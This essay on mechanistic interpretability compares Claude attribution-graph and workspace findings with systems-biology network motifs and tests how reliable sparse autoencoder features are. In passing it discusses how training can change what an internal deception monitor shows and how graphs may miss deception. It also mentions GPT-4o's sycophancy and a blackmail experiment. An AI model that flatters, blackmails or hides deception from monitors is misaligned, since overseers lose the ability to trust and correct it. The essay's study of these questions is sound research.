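The comparison is looser for capacity. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that many of the 25 were aspects of the same idea, and a new analysis found about six coherent ideas. That may well be right, but it shows how easily the comparison can be adjusted when a number doesn't fit. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but it supports their own theory.

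### Judging the findings by the six tests

None of these explanations is close to complete for Claude as a whole. In one example graph, features accounted for 80% of the influence on a lenient measure and 61% on a stricter one, and simplifying a graph to make it readable lowers the figure further. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. The line-break account is the most complete, since eleven attention heads in the first two layers are enough to estimate the character count closely, but the researchers don't know how Claude combines the lengths of earlier lines into one limit.

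The findings do much better on level of explanation. They explain why Claude answered "Austin" in terms of states and capitals, and why it broke a line in terms of the remaining space, much as a mechanic would explain a differential by its gears.

The evidence for discovered units is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none; each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the researchers trained larger substitutes. They then had to group features by hand, which is close to what Wentworth warns against. The line-break team first tried to read off quantities they had chosen themselves and made little progress, apparently because Claude used different variables. The curve they later found is a better candidate for a natural unit, but the method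 works best when researchers already know they are looking for a number.

The findings generalize well within Claude, but it is less certain that they generalize beyond it. In one experiment, Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the mechanism were active in all three languages. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let other researchers build graphs for open models, and Nanda has replicated some of the workspace findings on an open model. Soares asks for more, including strange exploits that researchers identify in advance. Gurnee and colleagues ran a somewhat similar test of their account, using "visual illusions", strings of characters that divert particular attention heads and disrupt Claude's counting.

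The robustness test is harder to pass. An attribution graph failed when the spelling was scrambled. The workspace account does give a reason to expect a dangerous plan to be visible in the J-space, because Claude struggles with complex internal reasoning when researchers suppress the J-space. But the training experiment shows that developers can change what appears there by training what Claude would say, so a warning sign in the J-space could fail in the same way as the lie-detecting feature in the earlier example.

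The finding most relevant to agency comes from rhyming poems. When Claude has to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active before it starts the next line, and they influence the words leading up to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different final word into 25 poems, and 70% of the lines ended with that word. Claude therefore represents a future outcome and chooses earlier words to reach it, which is a very small example of what Soares calls aiming. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they do not know how Claude would represent a more complicated goal.

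### The pragmatic and ambitious visions

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing full explanations of large models. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned from full reverse engineering to practical aims, an approach it calls a pragmatic vision of the field. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, defends the ambitious vision of understanding networks fully. Nanda and Gao both reviewed an early version of Lindsey and colleagues' paper, and each side can cite its results.

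A pragmatist can point to the effort involved. The team trained 30 million features, built a special interface, and often spent an hour or two on a single graph, yet got no satisfying insight for three prompts in four. Reading the J-space is simpler and already has practical uses. For example, when Claude read fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared there whether or not Claude said them.

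The best argument for the ambitious goal may be the team's own warning about safety checks. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no sign of deception in their graphs would be only slight evidence that a model was safe, because the method could easily miss deception. A simpler tool could miss it too, and researchers can't tell how serious that weakness is without knowing what else is going on in the network. The line-break study also suggests that some of the gaps in the method are temporary, since it explained attention patterns that the original graphs could not.

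Theory-first researchers have reason to side with Gao on this point. If alignment has to work on the first critical try, someone needs to know why a tool works, not just that it worked on weaker models. But fully reverse engineering Claude 3.5 Haiku would not be enough for them either. Researchers would know Haiku the way Deep Blue's engineers knew their program, and would still need a general explanation, like the one for the rippling curve, to predict what the next model will contain.

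## Systems biology as a precedent for moving from description to theory

Yudkowsky and Soares compare interpretability researchers to biochemists, which raises a wider doubt that the field may be doing natural history, describing and classifying specimens without general laws that explain them. Much of what attribution graphs have produced fits that description. But biologists have sometimes turned descriptions into theory, and one such case persuaded Wentworth that people can understand systems nobody designed.

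### Wentworth's change of mind

In *Book Review* (2019), Wentworth recalls a talk by a biologist who had used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit. When the biologist asked an electrical engineer to work out what the circuit did, the engineer refused because nobody had designed it for humans to understand. The biologist thought all of biology had this problem. Wentworth agreed, and used to argue that there was no reason to expect intelligible structure in organisms or in deep neural networks.

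He changed his mind largely because of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. Alon argues that evolution makes random changes but keeps arriving at the same small set of circuit elements, because the circuits have to work.

Alon's main example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which has about 4,500 proteins and makes many of them only when they are useful. For instance, it makes the proteins for digesting lactose when lactose is plentiful and glucose is scarce. About 300 of its proteins are transcription factors, which respond to particular conditions and switch genes on or off. Wentworth suggests thinking of their combined activity as the cell's internal model of its environment. Transcription factors can also regulate each other or their own genes, so together they form a network that processes information.

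### Counting loops against chance

Alon's map of this network has 424 nodes and 519 links. Each node is an operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the cell reads as one unit. A link from one operon to another means that the first produces a transcription factor that regulates the second.

Forty operons on the map regulate themselves. To decide whether 40 is a lot, Alon needed a null model, a calculation of what the network would look like if nothing but chance had arranged it. University of Helsinki's *Lecture 5* (2009), which follows Alon's chapter, works through the simplest one. Keep the same number of nodes and links, but let each link run between operons picked at random. A link then has a 1 in 424 chance of ending where it began:

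expected self-links = 519 × 1/424 ≈ 1.2

standard deviation ≈ √1.2 ≈ 1.1

distance of the real network from chance = (40 − 1.2)/1.1 ≈ 35 standard deviations

The same method works for patterns of three operons. In a feed-forward loop, X regulates Y, and X and Y both regulate Z. With N nodes and E links, there are about N³ ways to choose X, Y and Z, and each of the three links exists with probability E/N²:

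expected feed-forward loops ≈ N³ × (E/N²)³ = (E/N)³ ≈ 1.2³ ≈ 1.7

The real network has 42. Patterns that appear far more often than chance allows are called network motifs.

The original research paper, *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002), reports 577 links among the same 424 operons, 58 of them self-links. The textbook's total of 519 probably leaves out self-links, since 577 − 58 = 519. Whether the right number of self-links is 40 or 58, chance would produce only one or two.

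The figures for feed-forward loops depend much more on the null model. In the real network, a few transcription factors regulate many operons. Two such regulators will share some targets by chance, and a single link between them creates a feed-forward loop with every shared target. Shen-Orr and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling the links while keeping each operon's number of incoming and outgoing links the same. They also separated coherent loops, in which X's direct and indirect effects on Z push in the same direction, from incoherent ones. The first two rows of this table are from Alon's textbook, and the rest are from Shen-Orr and colleagues.

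| Pattern | In *E. coli* | Expected by chance | Random networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-regulating operons | 40 | 1.2 ± 1.1 | Links placed anywhere |
| Feed-forward loops | 42 | 1.7 ± 1.3 | Links placed anywhere |
| Coherent feed-forward loops | 34 | 4.4 ± 3 | Each operon keeps its number of links |
| Incoherent feed-forward loops | 6 | 2.5 ± 2 | Each operon keeps its number of links |
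| Operons in longer feedback loops | 0 | 0.18 ± 0.6 | Each operon keeps its number of links |

Under the stricter model, feed-forward loops are about six times as common as chance predicts, instead of about 25 times. The excess of coherent loops is still very large, but the excess of incoherent ones is marginal. Shen-Orr and colleagues found no feedback loops in over 80% of their shuffled networks, which contradicts Wentworth's claim that such loops are common in random networks but almost absent from real bacterial ones.

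Shen-Orr and colleagues checked every way of connecting three operons, rather than starting from a favourite pattern, and only the feed-forward loop stood out. This is a step towards the method Wentworth wants for finding natural units in neural networks. The search still depended on the team's decision to treat operons as nodes. They also say that different clustering rules would give slightly different boundaries for larger groups of overlapping links.

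### From a pattern to a reason

A surprising count is still only a description. Alon's group went on to ask what each motif does, and answered with simple equations.

Suppose a cell starts making a protein at a constant rate, while growth and decay remove it in proportion to how much there is. The protein settles at the level where production and removal balance. Alon, in *Network motifs* (2007), defines the response time as how long it takes to get halfway there. If both rates are 1, with time measured in protein lifetimes, the level at time t is:

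X = 1 − e^(−t), which reaches 0.5 at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Now let the protein shut off its own gene once it reaches a level of 1. The cell can then produce it five times as fast and still end up at the same level:

X = 5(1 − e^(−t)), which reaches 0.5 at t ≈ 0.11

A gene that represses itself responds more than six times faster, and its final level is steadier. If production rises by 20%, a gene without self-repression settles 20% higher, but a self-repressing gene still stops at 1. The University of Helsinki's lecture also describes a 2002 experiment in which Rosenfeld, Elowitz and Alon tracked a self-repressing protein in living *E. coli* with a fluorescent marker. A smoother version of the equation gives such a protein a response time of about 0.21 cell generations, compared with 1 for a gene without self-repression.

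The feed-forward loop can filter out brief signals. Suppose Z switches on only when X and Y are both active, as in one set of genes for digesting the sugar arabinose. When a signal activates X, Y begins to build up. With the values that Shen-Orr and colleagues used, Y takes 0.69 protein lifetimes to reach half its maximum, the level required to switch on Z. If the signal lasts only 0.5 lifetimes, Y reaches just 0.39 of its maximum and Z never switches on. When a long signal ends, though, production of Z stops at once. A simple chain from X to Y to Z would also filter out brief signals, but it would keep producing Z until Y had decayed.

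These derivations give a reason for the pattern to exist, and the lecture adds a reason for it to last. A change to a single letter of DNA can destroy a link, and in a large bacterial population every such change occurs many times within a day. Useless links should therefore disappear, so a pattern that remains unusually common probably helps the organism.

The recurrence of motifs across different systems is further evidence. In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) looked for motifs in networks from biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering. They found similar motifs in gene networks and a worm's nervous system, which both process information, but different ones in food webs.

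Some of the book's later examples come even closer to a general theory, because they start with a requirement and work out which designs can meet it. A cell has to measure a signal from outside, but the number of its receptors varies at random. If receptors only switched an internal signal molecule on, a cell with 20% more of them would register too strong a signal. In many real circuits the same receptor switches the molecule both on and off, which looks wasteful. In a simplified version, let R be the number of receptors, N the number of signal molecules, A the number switched on, and k₁ and k₂ the rates of switching on and off:

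k₁R(N − A) = k₂RA, so A = N × k₁/(k₁ + k₂)

R cancels out, so the number of receptors no longer affects the final reading. *Book Review* also describes a brute-force search for chemical systems that lay out a body plan reliably. Only a few tiny regions of the possible settings worked, and all of them used much the same mechanism.

### Objections to network motifs

Critics dispute how far selection explains this. Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, write that other researchers had questioned the adaptive account and proposed neutral ones, in which motifs arise without being useful. They found that a transcription factor's tendency to form feed-forward loops depends on how many operons it regulates. If so, some of the loops may be by-products of having a few regulators with many targets, which is the problem the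 stricter null model addresses.

Some of the 42 loops share links, so they are not 42 independent pieces of evidence either. According to *The 42 feed forward loops in the E. coli transcriptional regulatory network*, a table of all of them, seven involve the same two regulators, fnr and arcA. Removing the link between those two would eliminate all seven. Shen-Orr and colleagues grouped their 40 loops into 22 systems.

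Another objection is that wiring alone doesn't determine what a circuit does. The feed-forward loop filters out brief signals only if Z requires both X and Y. If either were enough, Z would respond immediately. In an incoherent loop, the output can rise and then fall again. Alon's 2007 review cites a paper on motifs by Ingram, Stumpf and Stark subtitled "structure does not determine function". Anyone who finds a feed-forward loop in a new organism still has to measure how its parts combine before predicting what the loop will do.

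A textbook of design principles features the circuits that biologists managed to explain. That some can be explained is enough to refute the biologist's blanket pessimism, but the textbook is poor evidence of how much of biology is intelligible. The published attribution graphs have the same limitation because they also come from successful analyses.

### Which of these steps has interpretability taken?

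Interpretability has produced many descriptions, and it has made some progress in finding structures that recur across models and in deriving their functions. The addition networks often learn the same circles, and similar rippling curves appear in different models. The argument for why the curves ripple resembles Alon's account of self-repression, since both explain a design by a known function and a known constraint.

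Interpretability researchers skip the null model more often than any other step. When an intervention on Claude has the expected effect, readers seldom learn how often a wrong explanation would have passed the same test. Wu and colleagues checked this on a small network, and a false explanation passed. In biology, the stricter null model shrank the result, but most of it remained. Interpretability researchers would benefit from knowing which of their findings would hold up as well.

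The argument from mutation is also weaker for neural networks. Random mutations keep breaking links in a bacterium, so useless links tend to vanish. Training doesn't necessarily erase a useless circuit, although many developers penalise large weights, which has a somewhat similar effect. A structure that recurs across trained networks might therefore be useful, or it might be a by-product of the training method.

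### Olah's case for a natural science

Biology influenced interpretability from early on. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth recalls that around 2014 most people assumed neural networks were an inscrutable mess. He says Chris Olah had seen some systems biology and expected the opposite. Wentworth would not be surprised if Olah had read Alon's book.

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), an essay about a network that recognises images, compares its approach to the first uses of the microscope, when people looked closely at living things and discovered cells. It makes three claims, which it calls speculative: networks consist of features, features connect into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. It also borrows the idea of motifs from biology and suggests that studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits.

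The essay answers the natural-history charge in two ways. First, a description can be a scientific claim that others can refute. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and for a small enough circuit they can work this out mathematically. Second, descriptions accumulate into something more general if the same structures keep turning up. Olah and his colleagues imagined a kind of periodic table of visual features. They admitted that if different networks had little in common, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope these stopped changing every year.

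Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's views in 2019. By Hubinger's account, Olah hopes that interpretability will move machine learning from trial and error towards deliberate design. Olah also expects a network's concepts to become clearer as it approaches human ability, and then perhaps increasingly alien as it goes beyond. If he is right, the catalogue might be least useful for the systems MIRI worries about most.

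Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop the comparison with natural science in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they call interpretability a "strange science". People made the mathematical objects it studies, yet researchers have to study them as naturalists would. Researchers can measure every number exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere, but they still do not understand the system.

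In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) argues that these advantages should make researchers more ambitious. He says that a closed, deterministic system built by people should be a good deal easier to understand than a living one, and biologists don't seem daunted by living systems. But he also says that AI urgently needs scientific theories, and he compares denying this to a structural engineer claiming not to need models of wind shear. He could not yet point to a case where interpretability had made AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as is publicly known, they didn't use circuit analysis. Potts wrote this in August 2025, about a year before the workspace study and its blackmail experiment.

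### Laws, functions and mechanisms

Philosophers of science distinguish several kinds of explanation, and the sugar-digesting genes illustrate three of them. Suppose someone asks why a bacterium ignored a brief signal.

- Mechanism: protein Y had not built up enough to help switch on Z.
- Function: ignoring brief signals saves the cell from making proteins it will not need.
- Law: any circuit of this form ignores signals shorter than a time that depends on Y's threshold and its rate of removal.

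With threshold T, as a fraction of Y's maximum level, and removal rate a, the law is:

shortest signal that switches on Z = (1/a) × ln(1/(1 − T))

With a = 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.69 lifetimes, as before, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 2.3. The formula applies to circuits that nobody has studied yet, while the description of the mechanism, though equally true, on its own covers only what happened in one cell.

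Mechanistic interpretability mainly seeks the first kind of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the search for falsifiable explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, and trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output. They contrast these with explanations that appeal to general laws or to a purpose.

Alon turned description into principle largely by finding out what each motif was for and deriving general results about circuits of that type, but neither is a mechanistic explanation under this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also place Varma and colleagues' account of grokking outside their definition, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of how efficient a circuit is. Yet that account predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it, so it passes the generality test better than most mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that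 work outside their definition is less useful, but interpretability researchers who followed it strictly would leave to others the kind of explanation that theory-first researchers value most.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do claim that there are mechanisms to find. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that a trained network already contains implicit explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of the structure of the world, and its internal steps use that structure to produce answers. An explanation is then faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.

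A faithful explanation of a network must describe how it computes its outputs as well as match them. One program might add 50 and 80 by rotating a point around a circle, and another might look up the answer in a table. Both give the right remainder after division by 113, but at most one of them can be a faithful explanation of the addition network. An explanation can therefore be wrong even when its outputs are right, which partly answers the suspicion that interpretability is storytelling. Faithful explanations aren't always interesting, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb, and then the faithful explanation is just as messy.

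They also concede that interpretability depends on a conjecture they do not try to prove, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form holds that humans can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such systems. This would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human ones. The theorem Wentworth hopes to prove about natural abstractions would support the principle, at least for concepts that any mind in the same world has reason to form.

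Some philosophers disagree with Wentworth about the units of description. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and each level has its own mechanisms, with no level more real than the others. They therefore argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict and intervene, rather than by whether it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

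The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Wentworth could accept that a network has several useful levels and still insist that, at each level, some divisions are much better than others. His manager would have failed to separate rocks from widgets whatever the purpose of the plan. But for Williams and colleagues, whether a division is good depends on the researcher's goals, whereas Wentworth wants it to depend on the system and its environment. His version would be safer for alignment if it is achievable, because units chosen for today's purposes may stop working when the model or the purpose changes.

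### Why a true mechanism may not be enough for MIRI

If the Explanatory View is right, a team that extracted a faithful explanation of everything Claude 3.5 Haiku does would have a true scientific explanation, and it would be unfair to call it mere description. But MIRI wants to know how a much more capable system will behave, and an explanation of Haiku might not answer that question, just as a complete account of one bacterium might not explain why other species use the same circuits.

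Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two limits that widen this gap. First, low-level explanations may not add up to higher-level ones. They point out that nobody knows in general whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from those of particle physics. Second, a mechanistic explanation covers the model, but the system that acts in the world is larger and may include tools, memory and other models. Demski's questions about agents that rewrite themselves or build successors concern these larger systems, so even a perfect account of one network would cover only part of the subject.

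Alon's success suggests what could close the gap. In the receptor example, a precise requirement forced a particular design, so biologists knew what to look for in cells they had not yet examined. A comparable result about minds might be a proof that any system able to pursue a goal through changing circumstances must contain a certain internal structure. Interpretability researchers could then look for that structure in trained networks. Biologists could state their requirement in one line: the reading must not depend on the number of receptors. Nobody has yet stated as exactly what it means for a system to pursue a goal.

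## Sparse autoencoder features and the choice of units

Alon's group could count loops in *E. coli* because earlier biologists had identified its genes. Interpretability researchers have no comparable list of parts. They can read every number in a network, but they have to work out which numbers belong together before they can say that two networks share a mechanism. Many use sparse autoencoders for this, and several studies have tested whether these find a network's own parts or only one convenient way to divide it.

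### Why one neuron responds to several things

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. In an invented example, a layer with two neurons represents three features by giving each one its own pair of values:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Prices | −0.5 | −0.87 |

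Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, so neither has a single meaning. The features are still easy to tell apart because their directions are 120 degrees from each other. But this works well only if the features rarely occur together. For example, a French text about dogs would produce 0.5 and 0.87, the negative of the pattern for prices.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list, f, which has one number for each candidate feature. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

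f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights and the b's are lists of constants, and training sets all of them. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. A common version of the training process reduces this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the numbers in f to zero. Researchers choose λ, the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. A newer version, TopK, keeps the k largest numbers in f and sets the rest to zero.

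Suppose that training has found the three directions in the table, and that the network reads a text strongly about dogs, which gives activations of −1 and 1.73. The encoder multiplies them by each direction:

French text: 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1.73 = −1, which becomes 0

dogs: (−0.5) × (−1) + 0.87 × 1.73 ≈ 2

prices: (−0.5) × (−1) − 0.87 × 1.73 ≈ −1, which becomes 0

The decoder multiplies the dogs direction by 2 and gets the original activations back, so one clear feature now describes the activity of two confusing neurons. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

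The loss does not measure what a feature means, so researchers label the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which each one is most active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstructing the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The features in Claude's attribution graphs come from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, so doubts about the method matter for those graphs too.

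### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth's rule that nobody gets to choose the ontology was partly a response to methods like these. His baseline in *The Plan − 2023 Version* is ROME, a technique that edits what a language model treats as fact and works on low-rank components of the network's weight matrices. The simplest such component detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to the output. Wentworth says these components inevitably respond to several unrelated things, just as neurons do.

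He thinks researchers picked low-rank components, like neurons and directions in activation space, because they are easy to measure. He sees the same mistake in the history of AI. Early researchers wrote concepts into their programs by hand, mostly picked bad ones, and failed. Their successors did better by training networks that learned good concepts, but people can't see those concepts.

Sparse autoencoder features are directions, so the objection applies to them, though less simply than to neurons. Training determines the individual directions, but researchers choose the number of features and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and they assume that concepts are directions of which only a few are active at once. If the network has natural units of that kind, those choices shouldn't matter much. Researchers can test this by checking whether different autoencoders find roughly the same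 features, as they should.

### Do larger autoencoders find the true features?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether the features form a "canonical" set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find such a set. The paper compares eight autoencoders, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI language model.

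"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by copying features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some copied features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others made it worse, because the smaller autoencoder already had that information and was now counting it twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On that phrase, the smallest autoencoder's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, about twice the rise in the larger one's.

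Small autoencoders are incomplete, but training bigger ones creates a different problem, because their features can be split into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, treating each feature's direction as a set of activations. The second autoencoder described 49,152 features using only 2,304 simpler ones, about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

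These breakdowns are informative but far from exact. Given only the descriptions of the simpler features, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The simpler features accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions.

The sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction of length 1, all at right angles. A small autoencoder can learn these six features and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use a single feature, "blue square", whose direction lies halfway between blue and square. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but they pay different penalties:

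blue and square separately: 1 + 1 = 2

"blue square": √2 ≈ 1.41

Training therefore favors nine compounds over the six features the network actually uses, as long as there is room for them. The penalty that makes the features readable also pushes them away from the network's own units. This is a clear example of what Wentworth warns about, because a definition adopted for convenience has determined which parts researchers find.

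### What changes when only the random seed changes

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

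They then matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles, so 0.7 allows them to be about 45 degrees apart. By this fairly generous measure, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

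Even with nine different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight autoencoders. Many of these unshared features look sensible. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label did well in a test of how accurately it predicted when the feature would be active. The closest match in an autoencoder trained with another seed responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only that second autoencoder would not have known that the first feature existed.

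The overlap was also higher for autoencoders with the older design, which penalizes the sum of activities, than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with the older design had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with autoencoder size. A researcher could therefore make features more reproducible by using fewer of them, but the smaller set would be incomplete in the way Leask and colleagues found.

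Later work has not removed the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can function similarly without learning the same features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that features that seem to have one meaning can have several, and that some features duplicate others.

We learn more from these studies about sparse autoencoders than about the networks. Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed, so every difference they found came from the autoencoders. The model may have natural units that autoencoders only partly recover. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more seeds had better explanations on average, so recurrence may be a rough way to pick out the better candidates. But neither a feature's readability nor a successful intervention on it is enough to show that it is one of the network's own parts.

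Interpretability researchers produced this evidence. Nanda and Sharkey both co-authored the study by Leask and colleagues. Theory-first researchers can base their argument about discovered units, at least, on the field's own results.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network

The evidence may not single out one explanation even when the units are just a handful of neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is so small that they could list every possible circuit and run each one with the rest of the network removed.

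They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. When the team tested just two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values, both got perfect scores, and the team found 159 ways to locate them in the network.

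Wu and colleagues showed that a false explanation of a small network could pass the usual interventions. Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations pass, and found that none of the networks they trained had exactly one. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

The totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. Two circuits count as different if one has a single extra connection, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Someone who wants to know roughly how the network works may not care about either difference. But the two algorithms that both passed do give different accounts of what the network does.

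XOR may also be an unusually bad case, because a network trained on such a simple task has plenty of spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, then levelled off. Language models have to learn far more for their size, so they may have fewer rival explanations. But when the team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

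### Does it matter if the units are not unique?

Many interpretability researchers would say that understanding a model often doesn't require a unique set of units. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes of autoencoder and using whichever suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make identical predictions. People still accept that physicists understand mechanics.

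The comparison is imperfect because physicists can prove that their two formulations always agree, which makes either safe to use. Two explanations of a network may agree on every input researchers have tried but disagree on a new one. Retraining or editing the network based on the wrong explanation could then produce unexpected results.

Wentworth accepts approximations too, as long as they are robust, so he would not reject autoencoder features just because their boundaries are imprecise. He would object that nobody knows where the approximation fails. For example, the smallest autoencoder was much less accurate whenever the phrase "make sure" appeared. That failure is harmless, but a feature for a rare, dangerous plan could be missing in the same way, and the average reconstruction error would barely increase.

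Other researchers are looking for better units. Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes the weights as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Training favors components that are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. A component for arithmetic, for example, should make no difference when the input is a poem. This method is closer to what theory-first researchers want, because the components must add up to all the network's weights, which determine what it does on every input. But people still chose the definition of "simple", and in the blue square example a reasonable-sounding preference for simplicity produced the wrong parts. The method would be more convincing if runs with different seeds and settings produced the same components.

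In 2025, OpenAI changed the network instead, training small transformers in which most of the weights are exactly zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, so its role is easier to read. This partly meets MIRI's 2018 wish for systems designed to be transparent from the start, and it leaves far fewer possible circuits to choose between. But a readable circuit in such a network doesn't show that an ordinary network does the same task in the same way. The approach solves the problem of units only for developers willing to build their models this way, and weight-sparse models take a lot of compute to train for what they can do.

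### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell want a definition that picks out the right units before anyone looks inside a network. A latent variable is a quantity in someone's model of the world that they don't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Two models can predict everything equally well and still contain completely different latent variables, a problem the philosopher Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables have counterparts in another agent's model.

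Their answer starts with two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, is that anyone can work out Λ from either part alone. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing one part is at most some small number ε:

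H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Temperature is their standard example. Two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can measure it in either one. Once you know the temperature, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk gives you no more information about those in the other.

A coin example shows why both conditions are necessary. The coin's bias is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. X₁ and X₂ are two separate runs of 1,000 flips each.

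| Candidate | Does it make the runs independent? | Can you recover it from either run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which side came up more often | No | Yes, the two runs agree about 98% of the time |
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately, to within about 3 percentage points |
| The full record of the first run | Yes | No, the second run does not contain it |

The majority side is easy to recover but leaves out too much. If you know only that most flips were heads, learning whether the first run had 550 heads or 900 still helps you predict the second run, which will probably have a similar number. The full record of the first run meets the independence condition trivially, because it leaves nothing about that run uncertain, but it includes a thousand details that have nothing to do with the second run. The bias contains what the two runs have in common and leaves out nearly all of those details.

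Even the bias is only approximately natural. No run of 1,000 flips can give its exact value. If 700 are heads, for example, the bias is probably between 0.67 and 0.73. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover but leaves some dependence between the runs, because the first run is still evidence of where the exact bias lies within the rounding interval.

### Why another mind would have the same variable

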